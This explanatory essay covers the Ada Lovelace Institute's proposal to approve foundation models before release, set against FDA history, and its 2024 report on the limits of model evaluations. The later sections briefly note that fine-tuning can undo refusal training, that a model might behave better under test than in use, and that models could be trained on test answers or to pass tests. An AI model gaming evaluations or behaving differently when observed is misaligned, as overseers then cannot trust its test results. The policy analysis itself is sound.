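# The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for approving foundation models before release, 2023 to 2024

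## How the FDA approves a high-risk device, and why it became a model for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. Its *About* page gives its mission as "to ensure that data and AI work for people and society". The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, founded it in 2018 with partners that included the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society. The foundation set aside £5 million over five years to start it, according to Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics*. The foundation still funds the Institute, whose *Our funders* page also acknowledges money from others.

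In December 2023 the Institute proposed that regulators approve the most capable AI models before they go on sale, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves high-risk medical devices. A related study from 2023 examined how AI companies involve the public in their decisions, and another from July 2024 examined whether existing tests can show that a model is safe.

The approval proposal concerns foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing text or producing images, and that other companies can build products on. The usual example in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares such models with Class III devices, the FDA's highest risk category for medical devices.

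### From poisoned medicine to approval before sale

Until 1938, a company in the United States could sell a new drug without checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in the autumn of 1937. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles and, with help from state and local officials, recovered most of the stock. It had the legal authority to seize the product only because the label was misleading,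 since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. From then on, a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II* of the agency's own history. This moved the burden of proof onto the company.

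Under the 1938 rule, however, a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, as the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, led to a change in the law. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused the American application because the safety data were inadequate. The 1962 amendments required FDA approval before sale and made companies show, through well-controlled clinical studies, that their drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about one-third of them ineffective.

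Medical devices became subject to pre-market approval only in 1976. The Ada Lovelace Institute's chronology jumps from 1962 to 1984 and omits the 1976 law, although that law matters most for a comparison with Class III devices. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) describes how concern about the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, spurred Congress to act. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk and created two main routes to market: full pre-market approval and a faster route known as 510(k).

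The AI Now Institute, an American AI policy research group, describes the history of FDA regulation as a series of public scandals, and the dates support this account. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that those who govern AI should act before a comparable disaster happens.

### The five steps

Class III devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, support or sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* guidance, the agency must find enough valid scientific evidence that such a device is safe and effective "for its intended use(s)" before approving it. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* page compares approval to a private licence to market one particular device.

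The FDA's *For Patients* guide divides the path for both drugs and devices into five steps. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the same steps and illustrates them with an invented product. This is a neural network, trained on images, that finds a suitable vein in a patient's arm and guides a robotic arm to draw blood from it. The Institute assumes that the FDA would treat the product as Class III.

During development, the first step, the company works out what the product is for and its risk class, because the class determines how much evidence the FDA will require. It also starts a quality management system, a documented record of its data, algorithms and procedures that inspectors can check later. The company can ask the FDA for feedback long before it applies for approval.

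Pre-clinical research comes next. For a drug, this means laboratory and animal tests, which usually wouldn't be needed for blood-taking software because it automates a procedure that people already perform. The Institute also places the choice of endpoints at this stage. Endpoints are the outcomes the regulator will use to judge safety or efficacy. They are agreed before a trial so that a company can't wait for the results and then choose a measure that makes them look good.

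The company then tests the device on people, under a plan that an ethics board reviews and the FDA approves. In the example, the developers run the trial at 15 sites with 50 patients each, 750 in all, and aim to show 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. If each patient counts as one attempt, 98 per cent allows 15 misses. With 750 patients the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the trial can measure accuracy fairly precisely. The effect on waiting times is harder to establish because the developers ask to run observational studies instead of randomised trials. Without randomisation, it is difficult to be sure that the device, and not something else about the clinic, shortened the wait.

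The fourth step is the FDA's review. Under the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, staff have 45 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to examine and 180 days to examine it, though major new data can extend the review by up to another 180. They may inspect the factory and audit the clinical data, and the agency can deny the application if the company refuses to let inspectors see its records. For the first device of its kind, the FDA generally also consults a panel of outside experts. The panel holds a public meeting and makes a recommendation, but the FDA makes the decision, so the Institute overstates the panel's role when it writes that the agency may delegate the decision to it.

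This is the most important approval gate, a point in development or release that a product can pass only with the regulator's consent. The start of human trials is an earlier gate.

Once an approved device is on sale, it is monitored for harm, which is called post-market monitoring. The standard conditions of approval require the company to report adverse events, file annual reports and apply again before making certain changes. The FDA's *Step 5* guide adds factory inspections, some of them unannounced, and a network of 350 health care providers who report serious injuries and deaths. The FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States* dates a further provision for software to 2022, when Congress expressly allowed the agency to approve a device together with a plan for future changes, so that planned updates don't need a new approval. In the Institute's example,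 inspectors review one per cent of the patient data every six months and read the company's internal emails after a safety incident.

A real product has since tested the example. In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, a robot that finds a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound and draws the blood itself while a trained supervisor stands by. It did not go through Class III approval. The FDA used a route called De Novo, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, so the Institute's guess about the risk class looks too high. The evidence, on the other hand, was of the kind the Institute imagined. The robot drew blood successfully about as often as trained staff, or more often, counting the cases in which it went ahead. (If it finds no suitable vein, it does not try.)

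### Why this works for a vein-finder

The vein-finding software has one intended use, so everyone agrees on what the trial should test. Successes can be counted because the needle either reaches the vein or misses. The potential harm is also direct and familiar. A needle goes into the wrong place in a clinic, where patients and staff are likely to notice and can report it.

Of these conditions, the known route to harm probably matters most. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that regulators can use pre-market approval even for products with many uses, such as general software for dispensing drugs, because people understand how the harm comes about and it always begins with distribution to customers, which the FDA can stop. In the Institute's account, approval works when it comes late enough for the regulator to identify a risk but before the risk has spread.

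### What the Institute admired, and where the FDA falls short

The Ada Lovelace Institute credits five features of the FDA's system with reducing risk:

- Scrutiny rises with the risk and the novelty of the product.
- The agency deals directly with developers from early development until after sale.
- It has legal power to demand a wide range of information, from trial results to, in some cases, internal emails.
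- The burden of proof lies with the developer, who cannot sell without supplying the evidence.
- The agency weighs safety against access to useful products, which over time has won it public acceptance and more authority from Congress.

The features support one another. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the Institute that a company has a reason to teach the agency about its technology if it cannot sell until the agency is satisfied. The Institute drew its list of features from interviews with 20 experts and a reading of the literature. Nobody compared outcomes with and without each feature, so it is hard to know which ones an AI regulator could drop. The Institute says only that the combination ensures safety "in most cases", citing an article on how FDA failures contributed to the opioid crisis.

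Cost is the most obvious weakness. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies and can leave a market with very few sellers. Congress has let small businesses pay reduced approval fees since 2002, but this doesn't lower the cost of the trial.

The agency also relies on the industry for expertise, and some of its advisers have conflicts of interest. The Institute says around 25 per cent of advisory committee members had conflicts "in the past five years", but the article it cites appeared in 2008, so the figure cannot describe the five years before 2023. The FDA does regularly waive its rule against conflicted members because it needs their knowledge. The consultancy McKinsey also advised the agency on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help them sell opioids. Advisory panels only make recommendations, so conflicted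 advisers can influence the FDA's decisions only indirectly.

The FDA's *Step 4* guide describes another route, the 510(k), in which a developer compares its device with one or more predicates, which are similar devices already legally on the market. The new device can later serve as a predicate itself. Reviewers of the system have found "predicate creep", in which devices drift over several generations from the use the FDA originally approved, although each resembles the one before it. O'Reilly, who helped to write the 1976 law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong* (2019) that its drafters meant this comparison as a temporary bridge. It has since become the main route, and slides from AdvaMed (2023), the device makers' trade association, list 3,759 510(k)s at the FDA's device centre in fiscal 2022, compared with 45 under pre-market approval. MedTech Dive reports that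 later blood-drawing robots will also be able to take this faster route, now that the Aletta has opened the category.

People who praise FDA approval as a model for AI usually have in mind the strictest route, which very few devices take. The Institute estimates that only about 2 per cent of medical software is in Class III.

### The calls for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of treating algorithms like drugs predates 2023, but it reached the US Senate that year. In May the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified that the most urgent step was to review the safety of AI systems before companies release them widely, "like we use with the FDA". The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio also called for FDA-style oversight of new models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's sources for this include a WIRED article headed "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials" and a July 2023 Senate hearing. When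 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for evidence on how to hold AI developers to account, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration.

The Institute complained that calls for FDA-style regulation of AI often gave little detail on whether the FDA's method suits AI at all. Researchers had written a good deal about regulating AI in medicine, where a product has a defined purpose and is used in the care of patients. But the Institute found no detailed analysis of how FDA-style oversight could apply to a foundation model, which has no single intended use for a trial to test.

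## The "Safe before sale" proposal to approve models before release

Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who led EU policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote *Safe before sale* to fill that gap. Of the 20 people they interviewed, nine came from civil society organisations, six were experts on regulating medical software (including former FDA leaders), three worked with leading AI companies, and two worked with firms that evaluate or audit AI systems.

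Stein and Dunlop warn that they interviewed a small sample and that many of the interviewees may strongly favour the FDA model. The interviews are therefore a good source on how the FDA works, but weak evidence that AI regulators should copy it. They did not investigate whether another regulator, such as aviation's, would be a better model.

### Where the gate goes, and why

Stein and Dunlop argue that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, and more novel, and that the harm they could do may be as severe. The harm could also reach further than that of a faulty pacemaker, which hurts one patient, because a fault in a model can appear in all the products that depend on it, and there may be thousands.

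"Safe before sale" supports its case mostly with expert opinion. For example, it cites Anthropic's 2023 warning that models could add to biological threats within two or three years if nobody took precautions. It also concedes that the risks are not fully clear and that attempts to model them are poor or don't exist. One interviewee, the co-founder of an AI think tank, said that clear cases of harm in medicine led the FDA to put the burden of proof on companies, while in AI it still falls on civil society.

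Severe risk justifies some kind of oversight, but does not by itself justify an approval gate. The case for a gate depends on where a risk starts and where it spreads, which are often different places with foundation models. Stein and Dunlop give the example of criminals who use GPT-4 to write code for phishing, the theft of personal data through fake messages. The ability may have arisen in training, when the model learned to write code in general, or only after release, when OpenAI let users make such requests. It could then have spread through ChatGPT, other companies' products or a leak of the model. Racial stereotypes in a model's output also have several possible sources, from the training data to the user's prompt.

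A foundation model's risks can spread before a regulator can identify them. Some become visible only when a hospital or school uses the model, and by then it is already widely available. Stein and Dunlop therefore propose two approval gates. The main one comes just before the developer makes the model widely available to businesses and consumers, because this is "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". It should catch risks common to many uses, while a later gate covers those that depend on a particular use.

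### What the developer would have to show

At the main gate, the developer would submit the results of its own tests and audits, along with an audit by an independent third party. It could also submit results from red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults, and from a "sandbox", a small release under realistic conditions that the regulator supervises. Until enough auditors and sandboxes exist, developers could release a model in stages, starting with vetted researchers.

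Stein and Dunlop insist on independent auditors because, they write, audits that companies carry out or commission themselves have consistently proved worse in other industries. The studies they cite come largely from financial auditing, where accounting standards already exist. Independence probably helps in AI too, but these studies can't show how much an outside auditor would find in a model when nobody has agreed what to look for.

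"Safe before sale" acknowledges that such standards are missing. It proposes starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency requirements, so that the regulator can learn from what developers submit and set fixed thresholds once benchmarks are agreed. The regulator would tighten the rules through binding guidance, which is quicker to change than legislation.

This leaves it unclear how approval would work in the first years. Stein and Dunlop say that the burden of proof should lie with the developer from the start, but not how much proof would be enough. If a developer can pass by disclosing enough information, the approval requirement is in effect a reporting rule. If the regulator can refuse a model because it finds the evidence unconvincing, officials would have to rely on their own judgement, with no agreed standard to apply.

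### The second gate and the other duties

Existing regulators would run the second gate, which would apply to high-risk uses. In Stein and Dunlop's energy example, a foundation model that had passed the main gate would count as pre-approved, much like off-the-shelf software in a medical device. A company that wanted to use it in a critical energy system would still need the energy regulator's approval, but would get it much more easily than for an unapproved model. The company would assess whether the model was safe for that system and what safeguards it needed.

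The gates are part of a longer list of 16 recommendations, most of which have a counterpart at the FDA:

| Stage | Main duties | FDA counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers notify the regulator of large training runs and document the model and its data. Cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of computing power. | Early submissions, device identifiers, quality records |
| Wide release | Developers submit tests and independent audits, and wait for approval. | Clinical trials and review |
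| High-risk use | Companies that deploy the model assess the risks of that use and seek a sector regulator's approval. | Extra checks on off-the-shelf software |
| After release | Developers and deployers take complaints, report incidents and near misses, and restrict or withdraw harmful models. | Adverse event reports and recalls |

Developers would also have to say in advance how they planned to change a model. A substantial change outside the plan would require a new audit or more red teaming. This matters because fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data, can change a model's behaviour after it has been approved.

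The proposal needs a well-funded regulator. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and they think an EU agency for AI would need far more. Mandatory fees from large developers could pay part of the cost, just as fees from drug and device companies pay about half of the FDA's costs.

### GPT-4, and which models need approval

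Stein and Dunlop compared the oversight of GPT-4 with the FDA's oversight of the highest-risk products it regulates. They drew on their interviews and on the system card, OpenAI's own account of how it had tested the model. They found that oversight of GPT-4 lagged behind "in all dimensions". Igor Krawczuk, a researcher in Lausanne whom they interviewed, described the way companies released commercial models as "build, release, see what happens".

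The general verdict is hard to dispute, since no regulator had to approve GPT-4. The authors used their own judgement to decide how far GPT-4 lagged on each dimension, and they acknowledge that the comparison is simplified.

"Safe before sale" leaves open which models should need approval. Its summary refers to the most capable models, such as GPT-4, while its recommendation covers "foundation models" and calls for regulators to clarify which ones. The paper suggests sorting models into tiers by two sets of measures. The first includes how general a model is, how easily others can adapt it and how the developer distributes it. The second includes the number of users, queries and products built on the model. But nobody can count a model's users before its release, so a regulator couldn't use the second set to decide whether a new model needs approval. At most, the regulator could use it to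 bring a model back for review once it had become popular.

The authors also leave open whether AI needs a new agency and whether a recall is feasible for a foundation model at all.

### Can a regulator approve a product with no fixed use?

In late 2023, the AI Now Institute brought together experts on the FDA and on AI to discuss whether there should be an "FDA for AI". In a January 2024 memo, it concluded that the FDA's approach best fits the application layer, meaning the products built on a model, because a regulator can check whether a particular product is safe and works. It saw "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to foundation models, above all in identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggested looking instead at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

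The fuller version, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), also criticizes AI policy for concentrating on dangers, whereas the FDA weighs a drug's dangers against its benefits. The makers of general-purpose models seldom claim benefits specific enough to test, so a regulator would have little evidence to weigh against the risks. This is a weakness in *Safe before sale*, because Stein and Dunlop want regulators to balance risk and benefit, but nearly all the evidence they list for the main approval gate is about safety.

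"Safe before sale" already addresses the first criticism. It accepts that it is hard to identify all the risks in a foundation model, but argues that leaving them to downstream companies is no solution, because the risks may already have spread. This is a fair point, especially for a model's general abilities. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with hacking is not using a medical or energy product, so no sector regulator would review the request.

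The two institutes also disagree less than it first appears. AI Now wants mandatory documentation for base models and regards approval before sale as potentially the most powerful stage of regulation. They still disagree about whether a regulator should be able to refuse to approve a foundation model or only demand information about it.

In *An FDA for AI* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, ask the more general question of when this kind of regulation works. They define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. It needs identifiable products and companies, and tests that measure the risk. The regulator must also be able to see that companies are developing and testing a product. Drugs largely meet these conditions.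 A molecule stays the same, and doctors have known for decades that many drugs can damage the liver, so they know what to measure.

Frontier AI, the most advanced models, fits poorly in several places. Users can alter a model through fine-tuning or by connecting it to other software, and it is then unclear whether the altered version is a new product. Regulators can't put probabilities on many of the possible harms, and some harms nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on the American mortgage giants before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in real use. (The limits of such tests are the subject of the Institute's 2024 report.)

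Enforcement is another difficulty, even in medicine. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on those drugs. AI developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. And unlike a failed drug, a model can do damage without ever going on sale, because someone may steal it. *Safe before sale* only partly addresses this risk, since it would require developers to notify the regulator of a large training run but not to wait for permission.

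Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The American drug law of 1906 gave the government no veto over new drugs, and the present system took most of a century to develop. Lighter rules for AI could likewise teach regulators what to measure. Large training runs need so much computing power that they are hard to hide, which supports Stein and Dunlop's proposal to track chips. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product, and the same would presumably be true of AI companies that release new models every few months.

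This is close to the gradual plan in *Safe before sale*. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the most severe risks, which are the best argument for strict approval, might materialise before regulators have finished learning.

### Cost and market power

Another objection is that requiring approval would protect established companies. Some people became suspicious when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI systems, and Microsoft also lobbied for licensing. The conservative think tank AEI has since warned that government licensing could become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". AI Now, which wants more regulation, also describes the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition.

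Stein and Dunlop accept that this could happen. They propose lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help with compliance. The European Medicines Agency has an office that helps smaller companies at reduced fees, and the success rate of these companies' applications rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020. Stein and Dunlop credit the office with part of the rise, though companies may also have become better at choosing which products to submit.

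Lighter rules for small companies make sense where harm grows with the number of users. They make less sense for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, which a small company's model could also have. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best when there are only a few companies to watch. If so, the system depends partly on a concentrated market, and subsidies for small developers would make the regulator's job harder.

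### How the proposal was received

*Safe before sale* left its clearest traces in other policy research. The AI Now Institute's memo lists it as further reading, and the institute's 2024 report refers readers to it on how the FDA reviews medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell cite it among several proposals for licensing. Some of these researchers knew each other's work. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was one of Stein and Dunlop's interviewees, commented on their paper and then co-wrote the introduction to AI Now's report.

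Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Institute who had contributed to *Safe before sale*. The quotation is about the failure of voluntary commitments, so it doesn't show that the approval proposal had gained support. AI Now wrote in July 2024 that any kind of approval before sale looked like "a distant prospect" in the United States.

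### What governments require

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, the Act's term for roughly what the Institute calls foundation models, have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

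None of these duties requires a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, although the Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it. The Act's rules for high-risk uses look more like Stein and Dunlop's second gate because they require an assessment before sale, but in many cases the provider carries out this assessment itself.

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had appeared by the end of 2025. Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was set up without legal power to block a release, so it tests models by agreement with their developers.

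The United States has moved furthest. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that on 2 June President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order creates no licensing requirement. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

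Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to organisations the government had vetted, but objected to making this "the long-term default", according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve releases, but two people familiar with the matter said the government was deciding who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

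The administration completed a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives said skipping the review would be risky. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also considers it licensing in practice, and points out that it was unclear which models the framework covered because the text was still secret in October.

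There is no sign that *Safe before sale* influenced any of this. The American measures grew out of alarm about hacking, and they lack most of what Stein and Dunlop asked for. Under them, a developer can't look up what evidence it must supply or what result would be good enough. The EU has nearly the reverse arrangement, with published duties but no veto before release. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation requires both tests and a veto that depends on them.

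The American framework also exempts American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stein and Dunlop's reasoning suggests that these models should not be exempt, because a regulator can prevent their spread only before release. A company can correct or switch off a model it keeps on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

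## The "Under the radar?" report on whether model tests can show safety

The approval gate in *Safe before sale* depends on tests and audits, because these make up most of what a developer would submit. Seven months later, in July 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar?*, by Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, which examines how much such tests can show. It concludes that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a foundation model is safe. The study uses "evaluation" broadly, to mean any assessment of a model's capabilities, behaviour, risks or effects.

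*Under the radar?* is based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts: six academics, four people from AI developers, four from independent evaluators, a consultant and someone from a government body. The interviews took place between January and April 2024 according to the report's summary, but between December 2023 and February 2024 according to its methodology chapter. British public research funds, including a programme of the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, paid for the work. According to the project's web page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, the national funding body UK Research and Innovation supplied the initial hypotheses, and the project covered the limits of evaluations from the start.

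Sixteen people are a small sample. But half of them worked for organisations that build or test models, which would gain if the public trusted evaluations, so their doubts deserve some weight. (Evaluators and academics would also gain from the research funding that the report recommends.)

### Benchmarks, red teaming and audits

The two most common kinds of evaluation are benchmarks and red teaming. Neither was designed to show that an AI model is safe.

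A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score and compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school European history to medical licensing exams. The evaluator puts each question to the model and counts the correct answers. Other benchmarks use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. BBQ, a test for bias, describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting, asks which of them was the secretary, and compares how likely the model is to answer "man" or "woman". A lopsided result is a sign of bias, but a model with an even result may still show bias on other kinds of question.

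The Ada Lovelace Institute found that benchmarks are popular mainly because they are convenient. A computer can run the same questions on many models and rank the models. Some interviewees said the choice of leading benchmarks was close to arbitrary, since developers often use whichever ones other large developers have used.

Red teaming comes from cybersecurity. At a Royal Society event, 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science played different kinds of disinformation spreader, such as a profiteer, and tried to make a model help them with tasks like promoting unproven products. A red team can follow up on an answer, as real users do, which a benchmark with fixed questions can't. But the result depends on who is in the team and what they think to try. If they find nothing, the model may have no serious faults, or they may have missed them. Red teaming is also expensive, and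 some subjects have only a few experts in the world. One interviewee thought it suited weapons risks better than discrimination, because testers at least know which weapons threats to look for.

The interviewees disagreed about how an evaluation differs from an audit. Two saw evaluations as part of auditing, and two others saw audits as a type of evaluation. The clearest difference was in scope. An evaluation examines the model, while an audit can also examine how the company developed it and makes decisions about it. In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Jones and Patja, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024), Jones added that an audit follows a standard procedure. When auditors check a company's accounts, everyone knows in advance what they will look at. By that definition, auditing a foundation model was hardly possible in 2024. This is a problem for the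 proposal in *Safe before sale*, which requires an independent audit at its main gate.

### Why a good score does not show that a model is safe

In aerospace and medicine, well-developed theory explains why a test result should hold outside the test. There is no such theory for foundation models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites 12 of its 16 interviewees on this point. A score therefore describes how a model behaved on one set of questions, and anyone relying on it has to guess how far it applies beyond them. A model that passes the bar exam may be unable to solve legal problems in general, or even similar problems in a different format. Safety tests have the same weakness, so a test for open racism can miss a model's prejudice against people who write in a particular dialect.

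Realistic tests are especially hard to design when the product, unlike the vein-finding device, has no fixed use. The developer of a foundation model doesn't know who will use it or for what, and some interviewees thought a safety test made no sense without a particular use in mind. An independent evaluator pointed out that aviation regulators define safety for a type of aircraft, not for all aircraft at once. The evaluator saw machine learning as the exception because people in the field try to test for every purpose.

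Even a sound test result can quickly go out of date. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a customer who fine-tunes a model can easily undo that training, sometimes without meaning to. Nobody can reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning, so the only way to know whether the safeguards still work is to test the new version.

Scores also depend on how questions are presented. The National University of Singapore's *Current LLM evaluations do not sufficiently measure all we need* collects results from 2023 and 2024 in which models did significantly worse when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, or labelled them (1) instead of (A). This makes it hard to compare models tested by different people. Independent researchers have sometimes got lower scores than the developer reported for the same model, and many developers don't publish enough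 about their prompts for anyone to find out why.

A high benchmark score may only mean that the model saw the answers in training. Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks. This can happen by accident, and the datasets are too large for anyone to rule it out. A company could also do it deliberately. "Under the radar?" cites the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cheated in emissions tests.

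Outside evaluators might catch such problems, but they need the company's permission to examine a model properly. British public companies must have their accounts audited every year, but in 2024 AI developers mostly chose whether to let evaluators in, and which ones, so evaluators had a reason not to offend them. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to a plan for testing models before release. By the following spring, the press was reporting that Britain's AI Safety Institute had also struggled to get early access to new models, though Anthropic later shared one with it. As Jones explained to Frazier and colleagues, a company that volunteers for testing exposes only its own faults, although its competitors' models probably have the same ones.

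### What a weapons benchmark measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) shows that a test score can be a poor measure of risk. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. If one model answers 50 per cent correctly and its successor answers 60 per cent, the successor has got about 367 more questions right. It probably knows more about these subjects, unless it had already seen the questions.

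A regulator would have to know much more to work out how much the risk of an attack has risen. The model's safeguards might stop it from giving the information to someone with bad intentions. That person might lack the materials or practical skill to use it, or might have found the same facts on the internet. The extra 367 answers could add almost nothing to the risk if they are in every textbook, or a lot if one of them supplies a step that attackers had been missing. WMDP can't distinguish between these cases, and Jones said nobody yet knew how to get from stored knowledge to the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

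Some tests come closer to showing whether a model is safe. The RAND Corporation ran a randomised trial, using red teams, to test whether a model makes it easier to plan a biological attack than the internet alone does. The trial measured the difference a model makes, which is what a regulator needs to know. The evaluations available in 2024 found little added risk, but that result applies only to the models of the time, and to planning an attack rather than carrying one out.

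Jones proposed recording test scores before release and incidents afterwards, so that researchers can learn which scores are associated with harm. He hoped that minor incidents would provide this evidence long before a disaster did. That seems reasonable for common harms such as fraud, but there may be few minor incidents involving biological weapons to learn from.

### How far the experts agreed

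In *Under the radar?*, 13 of the 16 interviewees said that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. They include all four independent evaluators and two of the four people from AI developers. The other three interviewees did not necessarily disagree, since the report's footnotes, which identify interviewees by number, list only those who made each point.

One dangerous answer is enough to reveal a fault, but no set of questions covers everything users might ask. A drug trial can't prove complete safety either, but it can estimate how often a drug harms patients like those in the trial. A similar estimate is hard to make for a foundation model because nobody knows what a representative sample of its uses would look like.

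*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds the same gap in arguments that a system is safe. Such arguments often depend on the assumption that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it didn't show in testing. The assumption fails if a cleverer prompt or an extra tool would have revealed the ability.

The experts were more divided on whether anyone could set meaningful thresholds, such as a score above which a regulator should step in. The report cites six as pessimistic, especially about tests that aren't tied to a specific use, and three as thinking it difficult but achievable with enough research. One independent evaluator, who also argued for testing one application at a time, is in both groups and may have been hopeful about narrow uses but doubtful about the rest. The footnotes don't cite the other eight interviewees for either view,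 so they don't show what most of the experts believed.

### Can a regulator block a model if the tests are this weak?

Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew rank three ways in which governments could use evaluations, starting with the one they consider most workable at present:

1. Exploration, in which officials with no specific concern test new models to learn what risks to look into.
2. Investigation, in which a regulator tests one model for a suspected fault. Jones's example is checking whether ChatGPT comments differently on a CV when the name changes.
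3. Licensing, in which a model must pass tests before release.

Licensing comes last partly because it would make the tests worse. If a company can't sell a model that fails, it has a strong incentive to train the model specifically to pass the test. A regulator could keep the questions secret, but then the public couldn't check them, and the government would need enough experts of its own to write them. Mistakes would also matter more, because a wrong result could keep an acceptable model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. Jones told Frazier and colleagues that "we are definitely not there" on using tests for safety sign-off.

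Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute also wants regulators to be able to block the release of models that appear unsafe. It cites *Safe before sale* with no sign of having changed its view, and suggests that evaluations could be part of the evidence for approval decisions. These positions are compatible because failing a test can be a good reason to block a model even if passing is weak evidence that the model is safe. The ranking applies only to the tests of 2024. *Under the radar?* expresses confidence that researchers could solve many of the problems with enough money and effort.

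But the findings change what approval could mean. *Safe before sale* puts the burden of proof on the developer, and if the 13 interviewees are right, no developer could meet it with evaluations. A regulator that insisted on proof would have to refuse every model. More realistically, a regulator would refuse models with known faults and approve the others on incomplete evidence. It would then have to give more weight to other kinds of evidence, such as a small supervised release or a credible plan for withdrawing the model. Model audits would help only partly, because they rely on many of the same tests.

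The evidence would often be inconclusive. Under an approval rule, the model would then stay off the market until the regulator was satisfied. If the regulator only had a power to block, the model would go on sale unless someone found a reason to stop it, which is roughly how American drug law worked between 1938 and 1962. *Under the radar?* doesn't choose between the two arrangements, and with tests this weak the choice would decide many cases.

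*Under the radar?* prefers tests tied to particular uses. Such tests suit the second gate in *Safe before sale*, which covers high-risk uses, better than the main one. A health regulator, for example, can specify what a model has to do in a hospital. But by that stage the model is already widely available, which was the reason for having an earlier gate.

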